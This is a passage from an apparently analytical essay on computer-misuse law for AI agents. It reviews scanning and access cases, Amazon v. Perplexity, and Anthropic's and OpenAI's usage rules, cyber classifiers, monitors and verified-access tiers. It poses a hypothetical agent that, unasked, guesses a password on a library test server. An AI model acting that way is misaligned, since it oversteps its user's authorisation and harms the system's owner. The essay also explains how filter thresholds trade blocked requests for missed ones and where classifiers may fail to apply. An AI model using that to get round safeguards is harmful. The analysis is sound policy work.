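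The CFAA also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. For this reason, much of the American case law comes from disputes between companies.

### Port scans in court

*Moulton v. VC3* (2000) is the American decision people cite most often to show that port scanning is legal. Scott Moulton maintained the emergency-call system of Cherokee County, Georgia. While checking the security of connected machines, he scanned a web server that another contractor, VC3, ran for the county. VC3 complained, and several weeks later the Georgia Bureau of Investigation arrested him, as The Register reported. Moulton sued VC3 for defamation, and VC3 counterclaimed under the CFAA.

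VC3 conceded that the scan had done no direct harm but argued that the time spent investigating it was a form of damage. Judge Thomas Thrash disagreed because the statute defined damage as impairment of data or systems. According to Martin Samson, who compiles summaries of internet cases, the court held that neither the port scan nor a throughput test, which measures how fast a connection carries data, violated the CFAA or Georgia's computer crime statute.

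Thrash decided the CFAA claim on damage, without settling whether a port scan counts as "access". *Moulton* is also a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. In 2001 Congress added a definition of "loss" that includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. A company in VC3's position could now count the cost of its investigators' time towards the $5,000 threshold, but it would still have to show that the scan was an offence.

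The Finnish Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2003. In 1998 a 17-year-old had scanned a bank's network for a way in and found none. The court convicted him of an attempted break-in (KKO:2003:36), and he had to pay for the bank's investigation. The scan was criminal because it was a step towards an intrusion that he intended. Huhtinen (2003), in *Valuable papers on the legality of port scanning and exploit code*, told a mailing list for users of the scanner Nmap that the court had deemed port scanning illegal, which is broader than what the court decided.

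A Jerusalem court took the same approach to intent in 2004, when it acquitted Avi Mizrahi of attempted unauthorised access after he scanned the website of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The judge thought that people who check sites for weaknesses without malice and without causing damage deserve praise. Moulton, the Finnish teenager and Mizrahi all made level 3 contact, so depth of contact alone can't explain why only the Finn lost.

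### Guessed web addresses

*United States v. Auernheimer* closely resembles the earlier example of a library visitor who changes record number 1041 to 1042. In 2010 AT&T's website had a login page for iPad owners that filled in a customer's email address if the web address contained the serial number of that customer's SIM card. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed serial numbers and saved the results. He and Andrew Auernheimer collected about 114,000 email addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiracy to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

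The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Neither the men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. The decision therefore didn't settle whether guessing identifiers is unauthorised access. In a footnote about New Jersey's computer crime law, the judges observed that the program had simply "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published", and that the trial had produced no evidence of a breached password gate, but they said they did not need to resolve the issue.

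The argument for treating such guesses as lawful is that the server gives the page to anyone who requests it, without a password. But a number in a web address can serve as a password. Many services let people share a private document through a link containing a long random string, and someone who guessed the string would know that the owner hadn't invited them. AT&T's serial numbers were much easier to predict. A court could reasonably distinguish the two by how hard the identifier is to guess, but the footnote in *Auernheimer* doesn't establish where to draw that line.

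### Gates and public pages

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had broken his department's rules by using his own valid login to look up a number plate in a police database for money. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases. Using permitted information for an improper purpose isn't enough.

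The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given part of it. In another footnote, the justices left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a login screen, or whether a clause in a contract or workplace policy is enough. Software can detect most technical barriers, but if written terms also count, an agent would have to find and understand the rules of every site it visits.

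The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the idea to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. The court reasoned that a page open to everyone has no gate to raise or lower, so the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply, even after the owner objects.

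The *hiQ* ruling did not settle whether scraping public data is legal under the CFAA, though lawyers often cite it as if it did. It concerned a preliminary injunction, for which hiQ only had to raise serious questions. As Ropes & Gray note, the trial court later found that hiQ's scraping and use of fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in December 2022, when the parties agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

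Website owners have since turned to other laws. Reddit is suing several companies over scraped content under the part of American copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. In December 2026, a New York judge largely refused to dismiss the claims against one of them, the scraping company Oxylabs (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). The judge did not excuse Oxylabs on the grounds that it also has legitimate customers and is based in Lithuania. Google has had less success against another scraping service, SerpApi. In November, a judge found that Google's complaint did not adequately allege that the content was creative enough for copyright protection, but allowed Google to amend it again (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). Neither ruling decided who will win. Scraping data about people raises separate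 questions under data protection law.

### A password found in software

German courts have dealt with a case in which a password gave little protection. In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a company whose software connected shops to online marketplaces. The software contained a readable password for a database on Modern Solution's server. He used it to log in and found that the database also held other customers' records, covering about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the problem, a blogger published it, and the police searched the programmer's home.

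Section 202a of the German criminal code punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to data by overcoming special protection against such access. In a case against a programmer, the defence argued that a password shipped to every customer in readable form protects nothing. A court in Jülich first declined to try the case, but the regional court in Aachen overruled it. The Jülich court then convicted the programmer in January 2024 and fined him €3,000. Further appeals failed, the last before the higher regional court in Cologne in 2025.

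AT&T's serial numbers and Modern Solution's password were perhaps equally poor secrets, but the German courts gave weight to the fact that the owner had installed a password at all. The resulting rule is at least easy to follow: finding a password does not give anyone permission to use it. An EU directive of 2013 similarly requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right that infringes a security measure. Under the German ruling, an agent's level 6 contact can be a crime even when the agent has every right to read the file that contains the password.

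The drawback is that the programmer would have had trouble learning how serious the flaw was without logging in. Reporting the readable password and stopping there would have been safer, but companies don't always take a warning seriously without proof that the password works.

### Protection for good-faith researchers

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services safer. The policy does not cover someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner. The department also said that prosecutors should not bring "exceeds authorized access" cases based only on a breach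 of a website's terms.

The policy gives researchers less protection than a statute would, because the department can withdraw it, state prosecutors need not follow it, and companies can still sue. It also fits AI agents awkwardly. An agent that comes across a server while booking a hotel and tests it for flaws is not accessing it "solely" for research, even if the test is harmless.

British researchers have no equivalent in the Computer Misuse Act. The Home Office has been reviewing the Act since 2021, and security industry campaigners have asked for a statutory defence throughout. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Unless Parliament changes the Act, someone in Cuthbert's position still has to rely on prosecutors' discretion. Germany's justice ministry published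 a draft exemption in November 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it.

Portugal changed its law in December 2025. Researchers there escape punishment if they do only what is needed to find a flaw, report it at once to the owner and the authorities, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. They may not use methods such as phishing, password theft or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. This seems a better model than the American one for rules on AI agents, because it bans specific methods as well as requiring a good purpose.

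### Laws that permit a specific level of contact

Some legislators have avoided the general question by allowing a named institution to scan within stated limits. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 does this for the computer security incident response teams that each member state must have. Under Article 11, the teams may carry out "proactive non-intrusive scanning" of publicly accessible systems that belong to the organisations the directive covers, such as hospitals and energy companies. The scanning must be intended to find vulnerable or badly configured systems and warn their owners, and it must not disrupt services. A team can also scan an organisation's systems for serious vulnerabilities at the organisation's request, and the directive doesn't repeat the words "non-intrusive" or "publicly accessible" for these scans.

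The directive doesn't define "non-intrusive". Port scans and banners (levels 3 and 4) surely qualify, while logging in surely doesn't. Level 5 is less clear, because to find a database left open by mistake, a team almost has to request something that a closed one would refuse. A short request that returns no stored data probably fits the article's purpose, but copying the contents would be hard to defend.

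Japan let a government research institute, NICT, go beyond scanning and try to log in to other people's devices. Japan's law on unauthorised computer access makes it an offence to enter someone else's password over a network, so in 2018 parliament amended the statute that governs NICT to exempt it. In February 2019 NICT began trying about 100 combinations of user names and passwords on internet-connected devices in Japan, using passwords that were obvious or that malware had already used. When a combination worked, NICT told the customer's internet provider, which warned the customer. A minister had to approve the plan in advance. The power was due to expire in 2024, but parliament extended it.

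The Carna botnet had used the same kind of login. Apart from the software that Carna installed, the difference between the two is that a legislature decided who could try the passwords, which ones they could try, and what would happen afterwards. In 2025 Japan also passed a law that lets police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. This is level 7 contact, and it normally requires the prior approval of an independent commission. None of these powers extends to a private company or its agent.

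### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

All these laws depend on being able to identify the person who made the contact. It is less clear who that is when an AI agent visits a website for its user. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) described the basic issue as whether the AI company commits a federal hacking crime if a user wants an agent's help at Amazon and Amazon doesn't allow it.

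Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to enter Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, the text a browser uses to identify itself, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. The Assistant had users' permission to enter their password-protected accounts, but in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was still likely to succeed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She barred the Assistant from Amazon until the case was over.

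According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social networks in one place. It had its users' permission to access Facebook, but it continued to do so after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after that letter.

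The Ninth Circuit vacated Chesney's injunction on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They then asked which person had used the tool to get in. Following *Van Buren*, they took "access" to mean entering a system, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains.

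The judges concluded from the way Comet works that the user, with Perplexity's help, was the one who accessed Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the earlier panel had assumed without much analysis that the company itself accessed Facebook. The judges in Amazon's case also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that, on Amazon's reading, ordinary users could be prosecuted for shopping with an agent.

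*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomed the decision as better precedent than the one it replaced. The decision's rule is also fairly easy to apply, since network logs show which machine sent a packet. But the path of the packets is a poor guide to who is in control. Perplexity's servers chose each step, and they would choose the same steps if the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre, where the legal result might be different. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, commented that the ruling will lead courts to examine exactly what software providers do for their users. Nobody has yet defined the point at which the provider becomes the one who acts.

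The judges kept their ruling narrow and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as accessing a site itself. Many agents with a terminal run on a developer's or a customer's cloud servers, so the fact that led the judges to side with Perplexity does not apply to them.

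On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw reported, but the ruling remained in place after a further order on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers had done, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its own, the main reason for the August ruling no longer holds.

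The amended case has gone somewhat better for Amazon. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done themselves, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

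### When nobody intended the access

Perplexity's users wanted the agent to visit Amazon. Suppose instead that the student asks an agent to find out when her library bought a certain book. The catalogue is down, so the agent finds the test server, tries "admin" as the password and gets in. She didn't ask for this and doesn't know about it. EFF, which filed a brief in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, observed that questions about an AI's own "intent" were irrelevant there because the Assistant was a tool. A court couldn't avoid those questions in the library case, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the British Act requires knowledge as well.

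If the agent is only a tool, its goals don't count as anybody's intent. The student intended a library search, and the developer intended to sell a useful assistant. On a straightforward reading, nobody has committed the basic offence in either country, although a human who typed the same password would have committed it in both. British law punishes recklessness about impairing a computer only if the person knew that the act was unauthorised. The American provision on reckless damage likewise requires intentional access.

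Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the instructions were broad. A user who tells an agent to get the data by any means necessary may well intend unauthorised access, even if the agent chooses the machine. The British Act expressly does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer, program or data.

A developer can also learn from experience that its agent sometimes breaks into systems. In English law, a jury may find that a person intended a result if that person knew it was virtually certain to follow from their actions. If a company's tests show that its agent guesses a password in one task out of 100,000, an intrusion is very unlikely in any single task, but the company should expect about a hundred over ten million tasks. It is uncertain whether a court would treat knowledge of that rate as knowledge of each intrusion. There are good reasons for a court to be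 cautious about doing so, since car makers also know that some of their cars will kill people. The case against the company would be much stronger if it had logs of a particular agent breaking into a particular site and let the agent continue.

Civil claims are more promising for the library, though not under the CFAA, which expressly bars suits for negligent software design. The library could sue for ordinary negligence instead, and the Ninth Circuit left tort claims open. But it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, such as the cost of an investigation.

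Intent usually doesn't matter in contract law. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the library's terms forbid automated logins and the student has accepted them, she could be in breach because of what her agent did without her knowledge. Goldman worries that site owners will put up more such barriers, and that people will incur serious liability because they didn't check whether they were allowed to visit. He also understands why site owners who have clearly refused access would expect the law to support them, and he sees no easy answer.

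## What do AI developers' rules allow an agent to scan?

People who use an AI agent have to follow its developer's rules as well as the law. A usage policy is part of the customer's agreement with the developer, who can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Automated filters called classifiers check a model's inputs or outputs and block requests in restricted categories, whoever sends them. Developers also publish norms for how the model should act when its instructions leave a choice open.

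Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published documents of each kind and revise them often. The comparison covers only these two companies, and the terms of Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral may differ.

### What users agree to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). The policy bars users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation, gaining unauthorised access, and bypassing security controls such as login systems. It exempts work on systems that the user owns or operates and work that the owner has authorised. It also exempts testing within the scope of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting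 flaws, or of a published vulnerability disclosure policy.

Anthropic's usage policy does not mention scanning. Anthropic added a section on compromising computers and networks to the version that took effect in September 2025. *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company did so because agentic tools such as Claude Code had created new risks, including malware and cyber attacks.

Anthropic also forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". This could cover conduct that American courts would probably not treat as hacking, such as copying public LinkedIn profiles, as in *hiQ*. Someone who used Claude to get past LinkedIn's attempts to block scrapers would probably breach Anthropic's policy.

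The clause could apply to scanning too, since Beckman found that many internet providers prohibit unauthorised port scans. A customer who had an agent scan from such a connection would break the provider's terms. But she might not be "circumventing" them, because that word suggests getting round an obstacle rather than ignoring a rule.

Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, regardless of what the users intended. The student whose agent logged in to the library's test server has probably committed no crime, but if the agent runs on Claude, she is still responsible for a breach of Anthropic's rules.

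Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, gives examples of prohibited uses. Users must not have agents attempt to exploit systems, overwhelm servers with traffic, or use stored credentials to get into another person's account without authorisation. One heading forbids "unauthorized data collection", which might cover scanning, though the examples under it mostly concern tracking and profiling people. The page doesn't list scanning, but that doesn't mean scanning is permitted, because Anthropic presents the examples as non-exhaustive and the page is older than the current policy.

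OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are less specific. They forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. A port scan does none of these things in the ordinary sense of the words.

OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. The phrase might refer to testing other people's systems uninvited, which would cover probes and perhaps scans. But it comes just before a ban on circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards, so it may instead refer to testing OpenAI's models.

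### What the filters block

In 2026, when Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it published a detailed account of the model's cyber classifiers. Anthropic says they sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block all of it |
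| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, password attacks, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Open-source intelligence, scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, and treat any block as a likely error |

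Anthropic's low-risk category includes "scanning or enumerating publicly accessible systems", which describes most contact at levels 3 and 4. It also includes open-source intelligence that identifies systems, networks or people, much of which is level 1. Anthropic believes such work tends to be defensive and does not consider the category highly concerning, but it still blocks much of this work to maintain what it calls a safety margin.

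A safety margin makes a filter block some harmless requests so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier gave each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocked everything above 80. A disguised request for an exploit that scored 70 would get through. Lowering the limit to 40 would block that request, but it would also block a network administrator's harmless port scan that scored 50. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and gives no figure for how many low-risk requests it blocks.

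A block is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular scan was acceptable. Anthropic states in its Usage Policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A scan also isn't permissible just because the request got past the filter. The filter's categories depend mainly on how much harm a request could do and how much it would help an attacker. The policy depends on the owner's permission, which a filter usually can't verify from the text of a request.

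Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, has the same emphasis. The rating starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which can include ordinary scanners. If it takes the attacker no further, the assessment stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak today would give an attacker no advantage, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, a jailbreak that only gets Fable 5 to run an ordinary port scan on a stranger's network should also rate as informational, whether or not the stranger objects, although Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion.

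Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover web scraping, evading anti-bot measures or solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software). Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which activities belong to each group. The cyber classifiers may therefore not stop an agent that disguises itself to get past a site's bot detection, even though the clause on other platforms' guardrails seems to forbid this.

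OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it introduced in early 2026. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists "high-scale scanning" among the techniques that help defenders but can also do harm. It does not specify how many addresses make a scan high-scale.

Rerouting makes sense for work such as finding new flaws, where the model's skill matters. It does much less to limit scanning, because ZMap sends the same packets whichever model starts it. The page predates OpenAI's current access programme, so some of these arrangements may have changed.

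### What verified members may do

Both companies relax their filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| Tier | What members can do | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
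| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised penetration tests, develop exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Carry out authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

The programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so membership doesn't appear to reduce Fable's safety margin. Every tier still forbids some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. The tier descriptions don't mention scanning.

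Anthropic says its Usage Policy "still applies in full" to members with Red Team Access, so a member who tests a stranger's server without permission breaks the same rule as any other customer would, even if the model no longer refuses to help. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, or on bug bounties and similar research they do independently. Work for clients requires separate approval.

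Anthropic seems to check who joins Red Team Access more closely than whose systems they test. An in-house team that applies has to prove its credentials and confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, but the published requirements don't ask it to submit those authorisations. Anthropic normally retains members' data to monitor misuse, so it may still notice a suspicious target afterwards.

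OpenAI launched a similar programme, now called Daybreak, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that filters alone are inadequate because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. Information about the applicant supplies some of the missing context, but not all of it, and OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

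OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a help page that the company was still updating in late November 2026, describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for organisations doing advanced, authorised security assessments. The filters loosen only if an approved member also turns Daybreak on for the request. With the newest models the page lists, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else.

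Members must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use activities carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Any one of these conditions is enough. If a client hires a penetration tester to examine ten servers and the tester's agent also examines an eleventh, the agent has exceeded its authorisation, even if the result is useful. OpenAI also considers the user's purpose, unlike the US Supreme Court in *Van Buren*.

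This definition may cover ordinary scanning. OpenAI has called high-scale scanning dual use, and scanners rarely have the owners' authorisation, so the definition, read literally, would make most internet-wide surveys abuse. But "proper" authorisation could mean whatever permission an activity normally requires, and most operators have never required permission for a single SYN packet. The definition also begins with the compromise of a system, which a scan doesn't involve.

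Another rule on the help page removes most of this doubt for Daybreak members. They may not use Daybreak to test systems unless they own them or have explicit authorisation to test or analyse them. Although membership allows more techniques, a member who ran an internet-wide survey with Daybreak would apparently break this rule, whereas OpenAI's general policies don't clearly stop an ordinary customer from running one.

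### One request under each set of rules

Suppose a customer of Example Freight, an invented haulage company, is worried about how it protects her data. She asks an agent to list the company's exposed remote-access services, such as SSH and Windows remote desktop, and then check which are unpatched. She doesn't work for Example Freight and hasn't asked its permission.

The agent could compile the list from Censys without contacting the company (level 1), or scan the company's addresses and read the banners (levels 3 and 4). If the company has 256 addresses and the agent tries three ports on each, that takes only 768 opening packets, which would hardly count as high-scale.

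For the second half of the request, the agent could compare the version numbers in the banners with public lists of known flaws. This requires no further contact with the systems but can give wrong answers, because Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the version number that the banner shows. To be more certain, the agent would have to send each service a request that tests for the flaw, which is a level 5 probe.

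| Text | List the services | Match versions to known flaws | Probe the services for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Usage Policy | Doesn't mention it | Unclear | Forbids it |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 classifiers | Low risk, may be blocked | Low risk, may be blocked | Low or high risk, depending on the test |
| OpenAI: Usage policies | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | Forbids it if it compromises a system, otherwise unclear |
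| OpenAI: Daybreak terms | Probably forbids a scan, unclear for stored records | Unclear | Forbids it |

Anthropic's ban on discovering vulnerabilities is hardest to apply to version matching. In one sense the agent discovers nothing, since the flaw is public and the server sends its version number to every visitor. But the policy refers to vulnerabilities "in systems, networks, or applications", and the agent has learned that this company's server probably has one. On that reading, the customer could break the rule with a Censys search, without sending the company any packets. Anthropic probably does not mean to forbid this, because it puts similar work in the low-risk category, but the policy's wording could be read as forbidding it.

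The word "analyze" in the Daybreak terms is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI requires explicit authorisation to analyse a system, and reading a Censys record is analysis in some sense. The more sensible reading seems to be that members need permission only to contact or test the system, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

The filter might let Fable 5 run a level 5 probe that the Usage Policy forbids. A routine check for a well-known flaw looks like "vulnerability identification that other models or tools can already do", which Anthropic classes as low risk. If the classifier instead treats the check as penetration testing, which is high risk, Fable 5 should refuse it.

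Suppose Example Freight's own network administrator makes the request in the same words. The Usage Policy allows every step, but the classifiers may still block the work because the text is the same. Defense Access would help, but only with the models it covers. The customer could also run the test if Example Freight had a bug bounty programme that included its remote-access servers, but bug bounty work is high-risk dual use, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably block it.

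Before going from listing services to probing them, an agent following these rules would therefore have to establish who the user is and what the company permits, neither of which is stated in the request.

### What the model should do unasked

The customer might instead ask only for the list, and the agent might test the services anyway. Anthropic's policy makes her responsible for those tests, but she may learn of them too late to prevent them. A filter might catch the tests, or might classify them as low-risk checks and let them through. Otherwise, whether the agent runs them depends on how the developer has trained the model.

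Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a document it calls a constitution, written for its mainline, general-access models. The chapter *Avoiding harm* generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes on its own judgement than for actions people explicitly request. It also generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do with Claude's help. Both principles make an unrequested probe harder to justify than explaining to the customer how vulnerability scanners work, because the agent would choose to probe and would send the packets itself.

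OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) has more detailed rules for agents. The model must stay within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and ask. If the model can't finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and seek approval, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. It must not engage in high-risk activities, including hacking, without explicit authorisation. These are root rules, which users and developers can't override.

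Under these rules, the agent in the library example would tell the student that the catalogue was down and ask what to do next. It would not try a password on the test server, because she had asked for a purchase date and had not authorised any login attempt.

The scope rule protects the user better than it protects the owner of the system. OpenAI requires authorisation from "applicable instructions", which come from users, developers and OpenAI, but not from the target's owner. Taken alone, this clause would let the customer authorise the hacking of Example Freight. OpenAI has to rely on its other rules, such as those against illegal conduct and compromising other people's systems, to prevent that.

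Under OpenAI's rule on side effects, the model should prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user and to non-users, and should keep its actions proportionate to the task. OpenAI's examples of side effects include sending emails, changing external documents and making web requests that contain the user's sensitive data. The list is only illustrative, and it doesn't include ordinary traffic to a stranger's server. Proportionality still gives a usable answer in simple cases. An agent trying to find out when a library bought a book can reasonably load the library's home page, but it has no need to scan the library's whole address range.

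OpenAI also recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, tool constraints, a time limit and a maximum cost. The example has no separate field for the systems an agent may contact, so a user who wanted to limit an agent to Example Freight's website would have to add that under the tool constraints or in the free-text field. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope. The model should also assume its side effects are real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it is probably in a test or simulation.

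Many cases will be harder to judge than one in which an agent takes on an extra task. The instruction "Check which are unpatched" is explicit but leaves the method open. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should fill in such details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent could match version numbers, or it could probe the services and get a more reliable answer. Arguably, the customer asked for the probe by asking for a result that only a probe can establish.

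The more cautious reading is that the customer asked for the check and the agent chose the probe, so the probe would have to meet Anthropic's higher standard for uninstructed behaviour. This reading seems better, because a customer who doesn't know the difference between reading a banner and testing for a flaw can't have chosen between them. The agent could match the version numbers, tell her the result is uncertain, and explain that a reliable test would need the company's permission.

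Both developers acknowledge that their models may not behave as these documents describe. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

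## When does gathering public information about people become prohibited?

An agent can harm a person without contacting any of her systems. If it identifies her using only stored copies of old forum posts, a club's programme and a company newsletter, it stays at level 1, but she still loses her anonymity. Loading the club's live page instead of a stored copy would raise the agent to level 4 but make no difference to her. Harm to a person depends more on what somebody learns, who learns it and what they do with it than on the level of contact, which measures what happens to machines.

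### How harmless facts add up

Suppose that Marta, an invented nurse, posts on a forum as "reed_warbler". Over three years she mentions that she works on a hospital ward, plays the cello in an amateur orchestra and grew up in Portugal. She also writes about her depression. Her region has 200,000 adults. If one in 100 is a nurse, one in 500 plays in an amateur orchestra and one in 200 grew up in Portugal, the expected number of people who fit all three descriptions is:

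200,000 × 1/100 × 1/500 × 1/200 = 0.02

Marta is therefore probably the only person in the region who matches all three facts. The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, which real facts often aren't. But even if the true figure were 20 times higher, a stranger would have a very short list of candidates.

The orchestra's programme names its cellists, and the hospital's newsletter once welcomed a colleague from Porto. Neither page contains anything sensitive, but once an agent links both to the pseudonym reed_warbler, Marta's manager can read about her depression under her real name. Someone can also start with a name and build a profile in the same way, by adding an address, relatives and a daily routine.

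This used to take an investigator hours of reading, and few people had a reason to spend that long on Marta. She relied on what privacy researchers call practical obscurity, which meant that anyone could have found her but it was too much trouble.

### Experiments on identifying authors

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it still is to identify people from their anonymised posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, so about 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

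These people were easy targets because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and weren't hiding. The researchers also tried 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had redacted and published. They judged that the agent had identified nine correctly, though nobody could check this against a list of participants. The agent named two others wrongly and refused or gave no answer for the rest.

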